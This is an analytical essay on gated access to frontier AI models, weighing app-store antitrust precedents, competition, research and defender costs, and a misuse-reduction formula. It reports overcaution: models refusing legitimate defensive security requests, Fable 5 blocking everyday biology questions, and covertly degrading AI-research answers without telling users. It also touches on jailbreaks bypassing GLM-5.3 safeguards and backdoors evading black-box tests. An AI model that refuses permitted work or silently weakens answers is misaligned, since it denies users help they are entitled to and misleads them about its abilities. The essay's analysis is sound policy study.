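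In advanced cyberattacks, a better model can find an unknown flaw that a weaker one would miss, so attackers would have good reason to choose the best model they could get. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attempt failed, but the criminal evidently expected that model to be better than those already available. The lag in cybersecurity also implies a *q* of about 0.5 to 0.8 on most assumptions about how fast potential harm grows. The range is wider because repeated attempts raise *q* and long chains of steps lower it. *m* is the least certain figure in the row because attackers already do a lot of damage with public models, and some would see no reason to change.

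The values of *d* and *q* shouldn't be chosen independently, because *d* tends to rise with *q*. For cyberattacks, 0.6 with 0.4 and 0.95 with 0.9 are both believable pairs, implying that between 24% and 86% of the harm a gate blocks comes back by another route.

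## Costs to competition

A gatekeeper that can turn away malware or misusers can also turn away competitors, and may cite security as the reason either way. Courts have examined this problem for app stores, mostly in lawsuits brought by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. In 2020 Epic hid code in the game that let players pay Epic directly, avoiding the 30% commission that Apple and Google charged. Both removed Fortnite from their stores, and Epic sued them.

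### Apple: a good reason for review, a poor one for 30%

In April 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, accepted in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* that Apple had a genuine security reason for banning other app stores from the iPhone. The court cited surveys in which 50% to 62% of iPhone users said security and privacy were important in their decision to buy one. Anyone who preferred lower prices to tighter control could buy an Android phone.

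Epic argued that Apple could copy its own Mac system, which lets people install software from anywhere and offers developers an automated malware scan. The court rejected this because the Mac system has no human review. A human reviewer can notice that a tic-tac-toe game has no reason to request health data, a check Apple could not yet automate. Epic had to prove that its alternative would be "virtually as effective" without costing significantly more. The American Antitrust Institute's *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* criticises this standard as very demanding, since Epic failed to meet it with a system Apple already ran.

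The ruling shows that Apple's reason was sincere and that customers valued it, but not how much malware the review prevented. The trial court had found only "some evidence" that Macs had more malware than iPhones.

Apple was less successful in defending its fees. The courts agreed that it deserved some payment for its technology, but not that this justified a 30% commission. One piece of evidence came from PC games, where the Steam store had long charged 30% but cut its commission to 20% when Epic opened a competing store.

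Apple also had to let developers link to other ways of paying. It then charged 12% to 27% on purchases made through those links, according to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026). On a $10 purchase, a developer who had paid Apple $3.00 would now pay $2.70 plus payment processing costs, which Apple knew would exceed 30 cents. The trial court found no evidence that any developer had accepted these terms. The Ninth Circuit's *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2025) upheld a finding of contempt against Apple but reversed a total ban on commissions for these purchases. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Apple may recover its necessary costs but may not charge for the security and privacy features it offers on external links, and it cannot charge anything until the trial court approves a rate.

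The dispute continues. Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours* reports that Apple has proposed a 15% commission. The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal against the contempt ruling, and 32 states and the District of Columbia backed Epic in November, as Levytam (2026) reports in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*. Epic Games says that most developers are too uncertain about future fees to send customers elsewhere. If so, the remedy has changed prices very little so far.

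### Google: warnings that ignored the risk

A jury found in December 2023 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly over Android app distribution. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in July 2025 in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (McKeown, 2025), and the Supreme Court later declined to hear Google's appeal.

The opinion describes up to 14 "scare screens" that appeared when someone tried to install an app from a website. The warnings didn't depend on the source, so a trusted developer's site triggered the same ones as an obviously criminal site would. Epic found that 35% of Android users who began to download Fortnite directly gave up after seeing them. Some may have given up for other reasons, and the figure is Epic's own, but it is one of the few measurements of how many users a legitimate developer loses to friction. If one direct download in 20 were harmful, and the warnings deterred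 the same share of people from harmful and legitimate downloads, they would stop 19 legitimate installations for each harmful one.

Google also paid developers and phone makers to favour its store. Under one programme, it gave 22 leading game developers money and other benefits for not launching on a rival Android store. These payments had no security purpose. By 2020 Google Play accounted for 95% of Android app downloads in the United States and more than 80% elsewhere outside China.

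Google Play had an operating margin of 71% in 2021. If that margin applied evenly to all its revenue, a $3.00 commission on a $10 purchase covered about 87 cents of costs, including payment processing and hosting as well as security. The exact figure depends on how Google divides shared costs between its businesses, but reviewing apps can account for only a small part of a 30% fee.

The court ordered Google to carry rival stores inside Google Play for three years and to let them offer Google Play's catalogue of apps, except those whose developers opt out. Google may check that the stores are safe and charge a reasonable fee for doing so, but it must show that its requirements are "strictly necessary" for safety and security. A three-person technical committee settles disputes. Epic and Google each choose one member, and those two choose the third.

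Security specialists disagreed about this remedy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law (CCPL, 2025) warned that criminals would probably exploit the shared catalogue, and objected to leaving core security decisions to an "unaccountable" committee. Microsoft, which would benefit from a more open Android, called Google's security argument untenable. It pointed out that Europe had already forced Google to allow other payment methods without a security catastrophe, though this is weak evidence of how risky new app stores would be.

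Epic and Google tried to replace the order with a milder settlement. The trial judge asked whether it was a "sweetheart deal" for the two companies at everyone else's expense, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Antitrust Accord Over Its App Store Meets Skeptical Judge* (2026). The companies withdrew the settlement in July 2026, and the original order took effect for app stores on 22 July. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* that Google charges each store $5,000 a year for security and policy reviews. Aptoide was the first new entrant, according to TechSpot's *Google Play is finally hosting a rival app store*.

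On 1 December, Google opened a voluntary scheme outside the United States that lets approved stores install apps with one tap. *Android opens enrollment for program that brings one-tap sideloading for app stores* (McNeal, 2026) notes that stores that don't enrol keep the old process. InternetUA's *Google відкрила заявки до програми альтернативних магазинів Android* (2026) reports a fee of $10,000 a year, with extra charges if Google finds malware problems. Samsung could easily pay that, but a store run by volunteers might not be able to. Still, a flat fee with extra charges for malware is much closer to a charge for vetting than a percentage of every sale is.

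Google has also lowered its commission on in-app purchases to 20%, from between 15% and 30%, according to QOSHE's *Google cuts app store fees in legal settlement with Epic Games* (2026). A developer who used to pay 30% on a $10 purchase could now charge $8.75, which is 12.5% less, and still keep $7. The cut alone should not lower prices by more than that, and developers may leave prices unchanged and keep the savings.

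### Europe puts the burden on the gatekeeper

In the Apple case, Epic had to prove that a less restrictive system would work. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead puts the burden of proof on the platform. It requires designated "gatekeepers" to open parts of their platforms and lets them keep security measures only if these are strictly necessary and proportionate. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for preventing developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, because Apple had not shown that its restrictions were necessary and proportionate.

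The DMA also forced Apple to allow other app stores, though Apple still checks every app. A gatekeeper can comply with the law and still discourage competition through its commercial terms. Under terms that Apple introduced in response to the law, developers who used the new channels owed €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million. An app with three million installations would owe €1 million a year. Under a 30% commission, it would pay that much only if it earned about €3.3 million. A free app with as many installations would also owe €1 million if it used the new channels, although it would pay nothing in Apple's store.

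Apple justified this fee partly by its security work, but the fee could have made some apps less secure. Landis, Bietti and Park (2025), in *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments*, point out that updates counted as installations for the fee. A developer could save money by not updating an app that people had installed in an earlier year, which might leave security flaws unrepaired.

The two motives are easier to tell apart in other rules. Apple used to require every iPhone browser to use WebKit, its own software for displaying web pages. Landis and colleagues report that nobody has shown WebKit to be more secure than the alternatives. Japan required Apple to allow other app stores but, partly because of safety concerns, did not require it to allow direct downloads from websites.

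### Four questions about a security argument

Landis and colleagues reviewed EU competition cases to help judges and regulators assess such arguments. They distinguish engineering concerns, where two systems can't yet connect safely, from vetting concerns, where the connection already exists and the company decides whom to let in. For example, an encrypted messaging service that has to exchange messages with a rival faces a difficult engineering problem. Vetting involves more discretion, so technical reasoning alone can't show that a rule is necessary. The best test is to compare the rule with risks the company already accepts elsewhere, such as those Apple accepts on Macs.

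Some cases combine the two. Apple reserved part of the iPhone's contactless payment system for Apple Pay. To open it, Apple had to build a secure connection and vet the companies that wanted to use it. Landis and colleagues consider these hybrid cases the most dangerous for competition, because the gatekeeper has two ways to delay a direct competitor.

The table applies the framework's four questions to Apple's ban on sideloading and to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. Of the two, Landis and colleagues analyse only Apple's ban.

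| Question | Apple and sideloading | Anthropic and Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Does opening up conflict with the company's commercial interests? | Yes, Apple could lose commissions | Partly, since wider access brings in revenue but also helps rivals |
| Do its security arguments favour those interests? | Yes, the review that stops malware also lets Apple charge for entry | Sometimes, depending on whom it leaves out |
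| What would have to change? | Little, because Apple already checks Mac software from other sources | Little technically, but Anthropic would have to vet and monitor more customers |
| What risks did it already accept? | Open installation on Macs | Access for about 200 organisations by June |

Anthropic has a stronger case on the decision to restrict Mythos at all. Apple earns money from its restriction, whereas Anthropic gave up sales to willing customers, which makes its security motive more credible. The publicity may have had some value, but a company that only wanted revenue would probably have sold the model more widely.

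The choice of whom to admit is harder to judge. In August 2026 Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to scan business customers' code for flaws. Security companies sell similar services, but those outside Project Glasswing couldn't apply to use the model until 6 October, so for more than six weeks they couldn't build a competing product on equal terms. Anthropic had a real security reason to withhold direct access, but this is also what Landis and colleagues call a hybrid case, because Anthropic controlled access to a capability that its own service already used. OpenAI is in a similar position, since it has its own code scanner and runs a programme that vets security companies.

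### Objections to developer verification

Android's developer verification raises the same issue in a simpler form. Google argues that an identity check will make it harder for fraudsters to return after a ban, and that developers will remain free to distribute their apps through any store. Verification improves on the scare screens in one respect, because the amount of friction now depends on the developer. But it depends only on whether the developer's identity is verified, so a fraudster who passes the check still faces less friction than an honest programmer who prefers to stay anonymous.

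Opponents have published an open letter under the name Keep Android Open. The signatories include F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for open-source apps, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. They object that Google is extending its control to apps that never pass through its store. Developers would have to give Google personal information even if they have no other dealings with it, and Google could stop an app's distribution everywhere by withdrawing the developer's registration. They also argue that Android already has protections, such as Play Protect, that don't require everyone to register.

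The last objection is the weakest, since scammers in Singapore persuaded victims to switch Play Protect off. The objection about control is stronger, because although preventing fraud requires someone to know who published an app, that needn't be the owner of the largest competing store. On the web, dozens of independent organisations issue the certificates that confirm who controls a site, although browser makers, including Google, decide which organisations to trust.

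The student and hobbyist exemption and the 24-hour process for installing unregistered apps reduce the burden but don't remove it. Enthusiasts will probably put up with the wait once. But if ordinary warnings made a third of prospective Fortnite players give up, a one-day wait would presumably deter more people from trying an unfamiliar store.

### Who gets the best AI models

Anthropic chose its first Mythos partners largely by how much damage an attack on their software could do. This makes sense for security, but it favours companies that are already large. A start-up with 10,000 customers couldn't meet a standard based on harm to 100 million people, however trustworthy it was. Organisations lobbied for places for two months, which suggests they expected access to be valuable. OpenAI relies on proof of identity, which is fairer to small companies, though it also limited its highest tier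 at first to organisations it selected.

A company denied access to a gated model loses about 1 − *q* of the value the model would have given it, where *q* is the quality of the available substitute. The gate also reduces misuse more when *q* is lower, so a gate that prevents a lot of harm will tend to cause large losses for the honest companies it excludes.

Honest companies may have the worse of the two values of *q*. A criminal can use a jailbroken model or a stolen account, while a security company that obeys the rules has to use either public models that refuse much of its work or an open-weight model that may be several months behind. While access is restricted, such a company could be at a greater disadvantage than some of the attackers it defends its customers against.

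No study appears to have measured these commercial effects. Security companies gained access at different times, in April, June and October, so researchers could compare how many contracts each group won before and after it was admitted. Companies admitted first were probably stronger to begin with, so the comparison would have to use changes in each company's sales rather than total sales.

### Can a developer refuse a competitor?

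In the United States, a company can usually refuse to deal with its competitors, and under McKeown's opinion such a refusal can be legal. Courts can order a company to deal with competitors as a remedy after finding that it broke competition law, as they did with Google. In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties only on designated gatekeepers. An AI developer with several strong rivals would be harder to designate than Apple, which controls the only route to iPhone users.

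AI developers have already refused rivals access to ordinary models. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's access to Claude. Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy, complained of less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and also cited a shortage of computing power. Two months later, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI for breaking terms that forbid customers from building competing services. OpenAI said that testing other companies' models was industry standard and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

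Neither decision was based on a risk of hacking or weapons, so they show how a developer may treat competitors when it can't cite such a risk. If the model were restricted, the same refusal could look like a safety measure. Safety and commercial motives are especially hard to separate when a developer bans distillation, because distillation can both spread dangerous capabilities and create cheaper competitors. Banning competitors from using a model to find flaws in their own software would mainly serve the developer's commercial interests.

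So far, Anthropic does not appear to have used Mythos to exclude rivals in general. Google, which develops the competing Gemini models, and Microsoft were among the first partners. No court or competition authority appears to have ruled on whether a trusted access programme treats competitors fairly. Neither company publishes how many applicants it refuses, so outsiders can't tell whether competitors fare worse than other applicants.

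### What an independent vetter could change

Some of these costs would exist no matter who did the vetting. Others arise because the company doing the vetting also sells competing products, or because customers can't easily go elsewhere.

| Cost | Main cause | Would an independent vetter remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, delay and mistaken refusals | Vetting | No, but one approval could be valid for several developers |
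| Refusal of a qualified rival | The vetter competes with applicants | Mostly, if the developer must accept the decision |
| A rival's plans disclosed in its application | The vetter competes with applicants | Yes |
| A rival's work visible in monitoring | The developer competes with its customers | Only if someone else also does the monitoring |
| The developer's own product gets the model first | The developer competes with its customers | No |
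| Fees far above the cost of review | Market power | No, unless someone also limits the fees |

An independent vetter would therefore remove only part of the second kind of cost. Even if another organisation had checked the apps, Apple could still have charged its European fee of €0.50 per installation. An AI developer could likewise accept all approved rivals, then charge them high prices or offer them little computing power. Preventing this would take a separate rule requiring equal terms.

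Monitoring is the hardest task to move outside the developer. The developer hosts the model, and its staff need to see suspicious requests to stop misuse quickly. When those requests come from a security company, they may reveal which products it is building and where its customers are vulnerable. An outside monitor could review the requests and report only likely misuse, but it would be slower to recognise new kinds of attack, and the data could also leak from it.

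Google's technical committee is the closest working model for an AI appeals panel. It can decide whether a security requirement is justified, subject to court oversight, but it doesn't vet apps. A similar panel for AI could hear appeals from refused applicants and require the AI developer to explain its refusals. Appeals would cost much less than having outsiders review every application, and a developer that expected to defend its refusals would have less reason to disguise a commercial decision as a security one.

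Decisions about access may not be neutral even when someone independent of the developer makes them. The US government had no competing model to sell when it decided in June 2026 who could regain access to Mythos 5, yet it chose only American organisations. Their foreign competitors had to wait until the government lifted the controls four days later.

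## Costs to open research and to defenders

Gated access also affects people who aren't selling a product. Researchers have fewer ways to examine a model, and people who defend computer systems lose help with tasks that resemble attacks.

### What researchers lose without the weights

A researcher who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune the model and look at its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The researcher can also publish results without anyone's approval, and others can repeat the experiment years later because the file never changes. Someone with ordinary hosted access can only send requests and read the answers, unless the developer allows more.

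*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the access that developers give to outside evaluators, who test whether a model could help with things like weapons or cyberattacks. It divides this access into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

Evaluators can have three levels of access to the model. With black-box access, they send requests and read answers, though they may also get a version without safety training or see the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets them see all the activations and the gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would alter the result.

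Depth of access matters because testers can't try every possible request. Black-box tests have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers, and even a full description of the training data wouldn't make up for that. Fine-tuning gives a better estimate of the most a model can do because it can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses.

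Charnock and colleagues combine the aspects into three access levels, from AL1 (black-box access and minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). They consider AL2, the grey-box level, clearly achievable. They think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and that existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. Companies have at times offered fine-tuning and word probabilities. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, but they worked from public information, so private arrangements may go further.

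Outside evaluators also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones.

A research programme could repair many of these losses without releasing the weights:

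| Loss | Could a hosted programme repair it? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes, on the developer's computers | The developer can see the data and the method |
| Activations and gradients | Probably, through a controlled interface | Some risk that users work out the model's design |
| Stable versions | Yes, if the developer keeps old versions running | The developer or a government can still end access |
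| Freedom to publish | Partly, by contract | Limits on security-sensitive details |
| The weights themselves | No | Researchers can't work without permission |

Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, shows why stable versions matter. Anthropic released it in June 2026 and within two months had changed how it handled requests about AI development, then cybersecurity, then biology. A researcher who asked the same biology questions in June and August could have got very different answers from a model with the same name.

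Charnock and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements as one way to protect a developer's secrets when research is published. A developer could also use such an agreement to suppress an embarrassing result, unless the contract lets it veto only specific security details and sets a deadline for doing so.

Open-weight models are a good substitute for Mythos 5 in some research. Someone studying how neural networks store facts can probably learn as much from a model a few months behind the best. But researchers can't find out whether Mythos 5 has a hidden dangerous ability by testing another model, so restricting access hinders safety testing of Mythos 5 the most.

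### Hidden limits on AI research

When Fable 5 came out, it gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without notifying the user. *Behold Mythos!* lists the methods, which included modifying the user's prompt and using "steering vectors", which alter a model's activations. Fable 5 openly passed cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The limits may still affect a few people heavily. If specialists in building large models sent one request in a thousand, and all the affected requests were theirs, the limits would affect 30% of their requests.

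The secrecy was worse for research than an open refusal would have been, because a scientist comparing models' skill at AI engineering could have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a lack of ability. But secrecy presumably made the limits harder to evade, since someone who knows a filter has caught them can rephrase the request.

After a day of criticism, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, but warned that users might see more mistaken blocks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised that week, says the company kept the limits because it doesn't want to speed up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe that risk is. The limits target tasks such as designing the systems that train large models, and Anthropic expects them not to affect the vast majority of AI research.

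Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals entirely. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic can still use its best model to advance frontier AI, so limiting everyone else slows its rivals more than the field. Making the refusals visible doesn't address this objection. The restriction makes the world safer only if Anthropic's own safeguards are good enough to justify the lead this gives it.

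### Access for biologists

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, including everyday health questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that developing a more precise filter first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August the company retrained the filter, which reduced biology blocks by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

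The System Card describes an exercise that gives some idea of what those researchers were missing. Six two-person teams, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. The loss from the block was smaller than these figures suggest, because biologists could still use the weaker model.

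Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists restores some of this access, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges in its description of the program that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. Any researcher may apply to Anthropic for up to $50,000 in credits per scientific project, but a biologist without an institution may still have trouble getting past the safeguards.

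### How often safeguards refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three AI models refused 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6%.

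The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off ways into a computer) and 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, the two highest refusal rates. They refused no requests about reading activity logs.

Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. But the published rates imply that only about 120 requests contained such words, so roughly seven in eight refusals must have had another cause. Campbell and colleagues also found that a request's overall meaning predicted refusal much better than keywords did.

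The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the mention of authorisation from the same tasks, refusals fell to 13.7%, so riskier requests may not fully explain the difference. Some of that fall could be chance, since a model that refuses once may answer the next time.

A model can't check a user's claim to have permission, and attackers make the same claim, so some suspicion is reasonable. A trusted access programme can check the claim outside the conversation, so the result is as much an argument for vetting people as a criticism of refusals.

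These rates don't describe current models, because all three date from 2024. They also include vague advice as refusals, and the researchers identified refusals by matching common phrases. Fable 5 may block more security work, because Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. In its post on redeploying the model, Anthropic calls these requests a "safety margin" and says it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

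Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose a finer rule, under which developers would weigh how much an answer contributes to an attack against how much it helps defence and how often legitimate users need it. Campbell and colleagues want models to analyse intent, whereas Linder and colleagues base the decision on a request's technical content. Content is harder to fake than a stated purpose, but developers can't use it to tell a defender from an attacker when both would send the same request.

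The US export order in June made refusals a subject of public dispute. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen the Amazon findings behind the order and said they involved prompts for defensive work. Luta Security later argued that Anthropic's tightened safeguards made defenders slower than attackers.

Dozens of security experts also signed an open letter asking the government to restore Fable 5. According to CyberScoop, they argued that models of this class "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If so, defenders could do much of the same work with another model, and the shutdown hindered them less than the protest suggests.

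### Organisations outside the restricted releases

European institutions had no access to Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several governments demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems European banks and governments use every day. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, meanwhile, gave the European Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP.

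On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have it. The export order shut ENISA out less than two weeks after the Bloomberg report. ENISA had Mythos 5 by September, according to MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

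Europe still got some benefit despite its exclusion, because European users also receive the update when Microsoft or Mozilla repairs a flaw. The members' work helped much less with software that only a European bank or ministry uses, and officials who couldn't see the findings had little basis for deciding which systems to protect first.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt describe a similar gap in the United States, where Glasswing did not cover software written specifically for the government, and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved than technology companies. Access alone might not have helped these operators much, since Mythos cost roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

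Organisations outside the programme could use public models instead. The Canadian province of Alberta has used Claude's public Opus and Sonnet models since 2025 to find and repair flaws in government systems. Anthropic reported in May that companies had used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after the launch of Anthropic's code-scanning tool. That tool was for business customers, so the figure gives little evidence of how a rural hospital or a small water utility coped.

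### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The main reply to complaints about exclusion is that early access let members repair important software before attackers had an equally capable model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many repairs as usual. In the first weeks, 10,000 serious flaws were found, but Anthropic hasn't given a total for how many its partners had fixed.

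Repairs to open-source software are publicly recorded, and they have been slow. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects, which had repaired 97 (6%), according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). Anthropic pointed out that maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 202 repairs in Anthropic's detailed ledger and 421 on its dashboard nearly five months into the project. By then the 90 days had ended, or nearly ended, for everything reported by 22 May, yet even the higher count equals only 26% of those reports. Garrity also calculates that the ledger's repairs are 0.8% of all 26,153 findings, but that percentage is less informative because people hadn't yet checked most of them.

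Some findings were also less serious than they first appeared. Among those rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. If the partners' count of 10,000 serious flaws also relied on Claude's ratings, the same proportional reduction would bring it to about 5,600. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but readers can check the ratings in Anthropic's ledger.

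Large companies can assign staff to repair their own code, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Early access therefore helps most where members control the software, which supports Anthropic's decision to start with big suppliers. Most outsiders may have needed people to make repairs more than they needed the best model. Customers using a public model on their own code repaired more flaws in three weeks than the open-source projects did in nearly five months, although Anthropic doesn't say how serious those flaws were.

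In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. The credits pay for AI use rather than volunteers' time, so their value depends on how much of the checking and repair AI can take over.

### Honest applicants refused for each attacker stopped

A developer that vets applicants accurately can still refuse many honest ones when few applicants are malicious. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 is malicious, and the developer catches 90% of malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 1% of honest ones. Among a million applicants, it would stop 90 of the 100 malicious ones and refuse 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, or about 111 honest applicants for each malicious one stopped.

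In general, if *p* is the malicious share, *c* the share of malicious applicants caught and *f* the share of honest applicants refused, the ratio is

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*cp*).

Whether this loss is justified depends on how much each mistaken refusal costs and how much harm attackers would have done. Suppose each mistaken refusal costs $5,000 in lost work (an invented figure). Some of the blocked harm will still occur because attackers can switch to another model. For advanced cyberattacks, the ranges given earlier for *d* and *q* imply that between 24% and 86% of it returns. To break even, the restrictions would therefore have to block between about $6,600 ($5,000 / 0.76) and $35,700 ($5,000 / 0.14) of harm for each mistaken refusal.

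| Malicious applicants | Honest refusals per attacker stopped | Cost of those refusals | Harm per attacker at which vetting breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 | $5,500 | $7,200 to $39,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | $56,000 | $73,000 to $400,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 111 | $560,000 | $730,000 to $4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,111 | $5.6 million | $7.3 million to $40 million |

If one in 10,000 applicants is malicious, vetting could be worthwhile for a model that lets a typical attacker shut down a hospital network, but not for one that mostly helps people write better phishing emails. The case is stronger for biological weapons, where the possible harm is far greater. Even if only one in 100,000 is malicious, and using the less favourable end of the range, vetting would be worth its cost if that applicant had a 1% chance of starting an epidemic that did more than $4 billion of damage.

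The table leaves out the time that honest applicants who get in spend applying. If one applicant in 10,000 is an attacker, the developer must check about 11,100 people to stop one attack​er. If applying takes an hour worth $50, that adds $560,000, as much as all the mistaken refusals cost. A refused defender may also suffer an attack that the model could have helped prevent, which could cost far more than $5,000.

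However, the ratio doesn't count attackers whom vetting deters from applying. If vetting deters nine in ten attackers, the malicious share of applicants falls and the ratio gets about ten times worse, even though the programme is working better.

Appeals could reduce the burden on honest people. If appeals readmitted 80% of the honest people refused but also let in a tenth of the attackers whom vetting had caught, the developer would stop 81% of attackers instead of 90%. The number of honest people refused for each attacker stopped would fall from 111 to about 25.

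## An estimate of how much gated access reduces misuse

Refusing honest applicants is easier to justify if the gate prevents a lot of harm. The formula for the share it prevents is

reduction = *m* × *b* × (1 − *d* × *q*),

where *m* is the share of misuse that would run through the model if it were open to all, *b* the share of that misuse the gate stops, *d* the share of blocked misusers who switch to something else, and *q* the quality of their substitute.

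Researchers have measured *q* only indirectly, by comparing what models can do rather than how much harm people do with them. Jailbreak tests provide evidence on *b*, but no developer has published how many malicious applicants it admits. The evidence on *d* comes mostly from studies of burglars, importers and scammers in Singapore, plus a few reports on banned AI users. The value of *m* is an assumption.

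### Why app store figures can't stand in for *b*

Multiples that compare malware rates between two channels don't measure *b*, because they compare what people install from each channel, whereas *b* compares what offenders attempt with what gets through. Google's latest multiple is 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. If that difference were due entirely to the store's controls, they would stop 1 − 1/90, or 99%, of malware. The multiple of 2.4 from antivirus records would imply 58%. But two stores that review nothing would also differ by a multiple of 90 if 9% of the apps submitted to one were malicious, compared with 0.1% at the other.

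The 86% fall in Singapore's malware-enabled scams between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024 seems a more direct measure of how much gated access reduces misuse, but it is still an optimistic one. Google's block narrowly targeted the route those scammers relied on, banks were adding their own protections, and most of the fall came before the block began. Phone owners also wanted the protection. A year later, cases were only 47% below their 2023 level.

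### How good the substitutes were, and when

Claude Mythos Preview is the best test so far of how *q* changes after a restricted release. When Anthropic restricted it in April 2026, other models were much worse at writing attacks. Epoch AI calls the model a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code. In an Anthropic test, it worked backwards from 18 recent Firefox fixes and built working attacks from 8. Anthropic's public models built fewer, even with their safeguards off.

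The lead was smaller for easier work. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, as matching Mythos at finding bugs, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. A *q* of 0.3 for the first weeks is a compromise between tasks that had hardly any substitute and tasks that cheap public models could already do.

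Mythos Preview's lead in writing attacks lasted less than five months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The ratio is 0.89, and the difference could be due to chance. If these were independent attempts on the same target, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once with GLM-5.3 and 77% with Mythos Preview, a ratio of 0.95.

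GLM-5.3's safeguards would hardly slow an attacker. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it.

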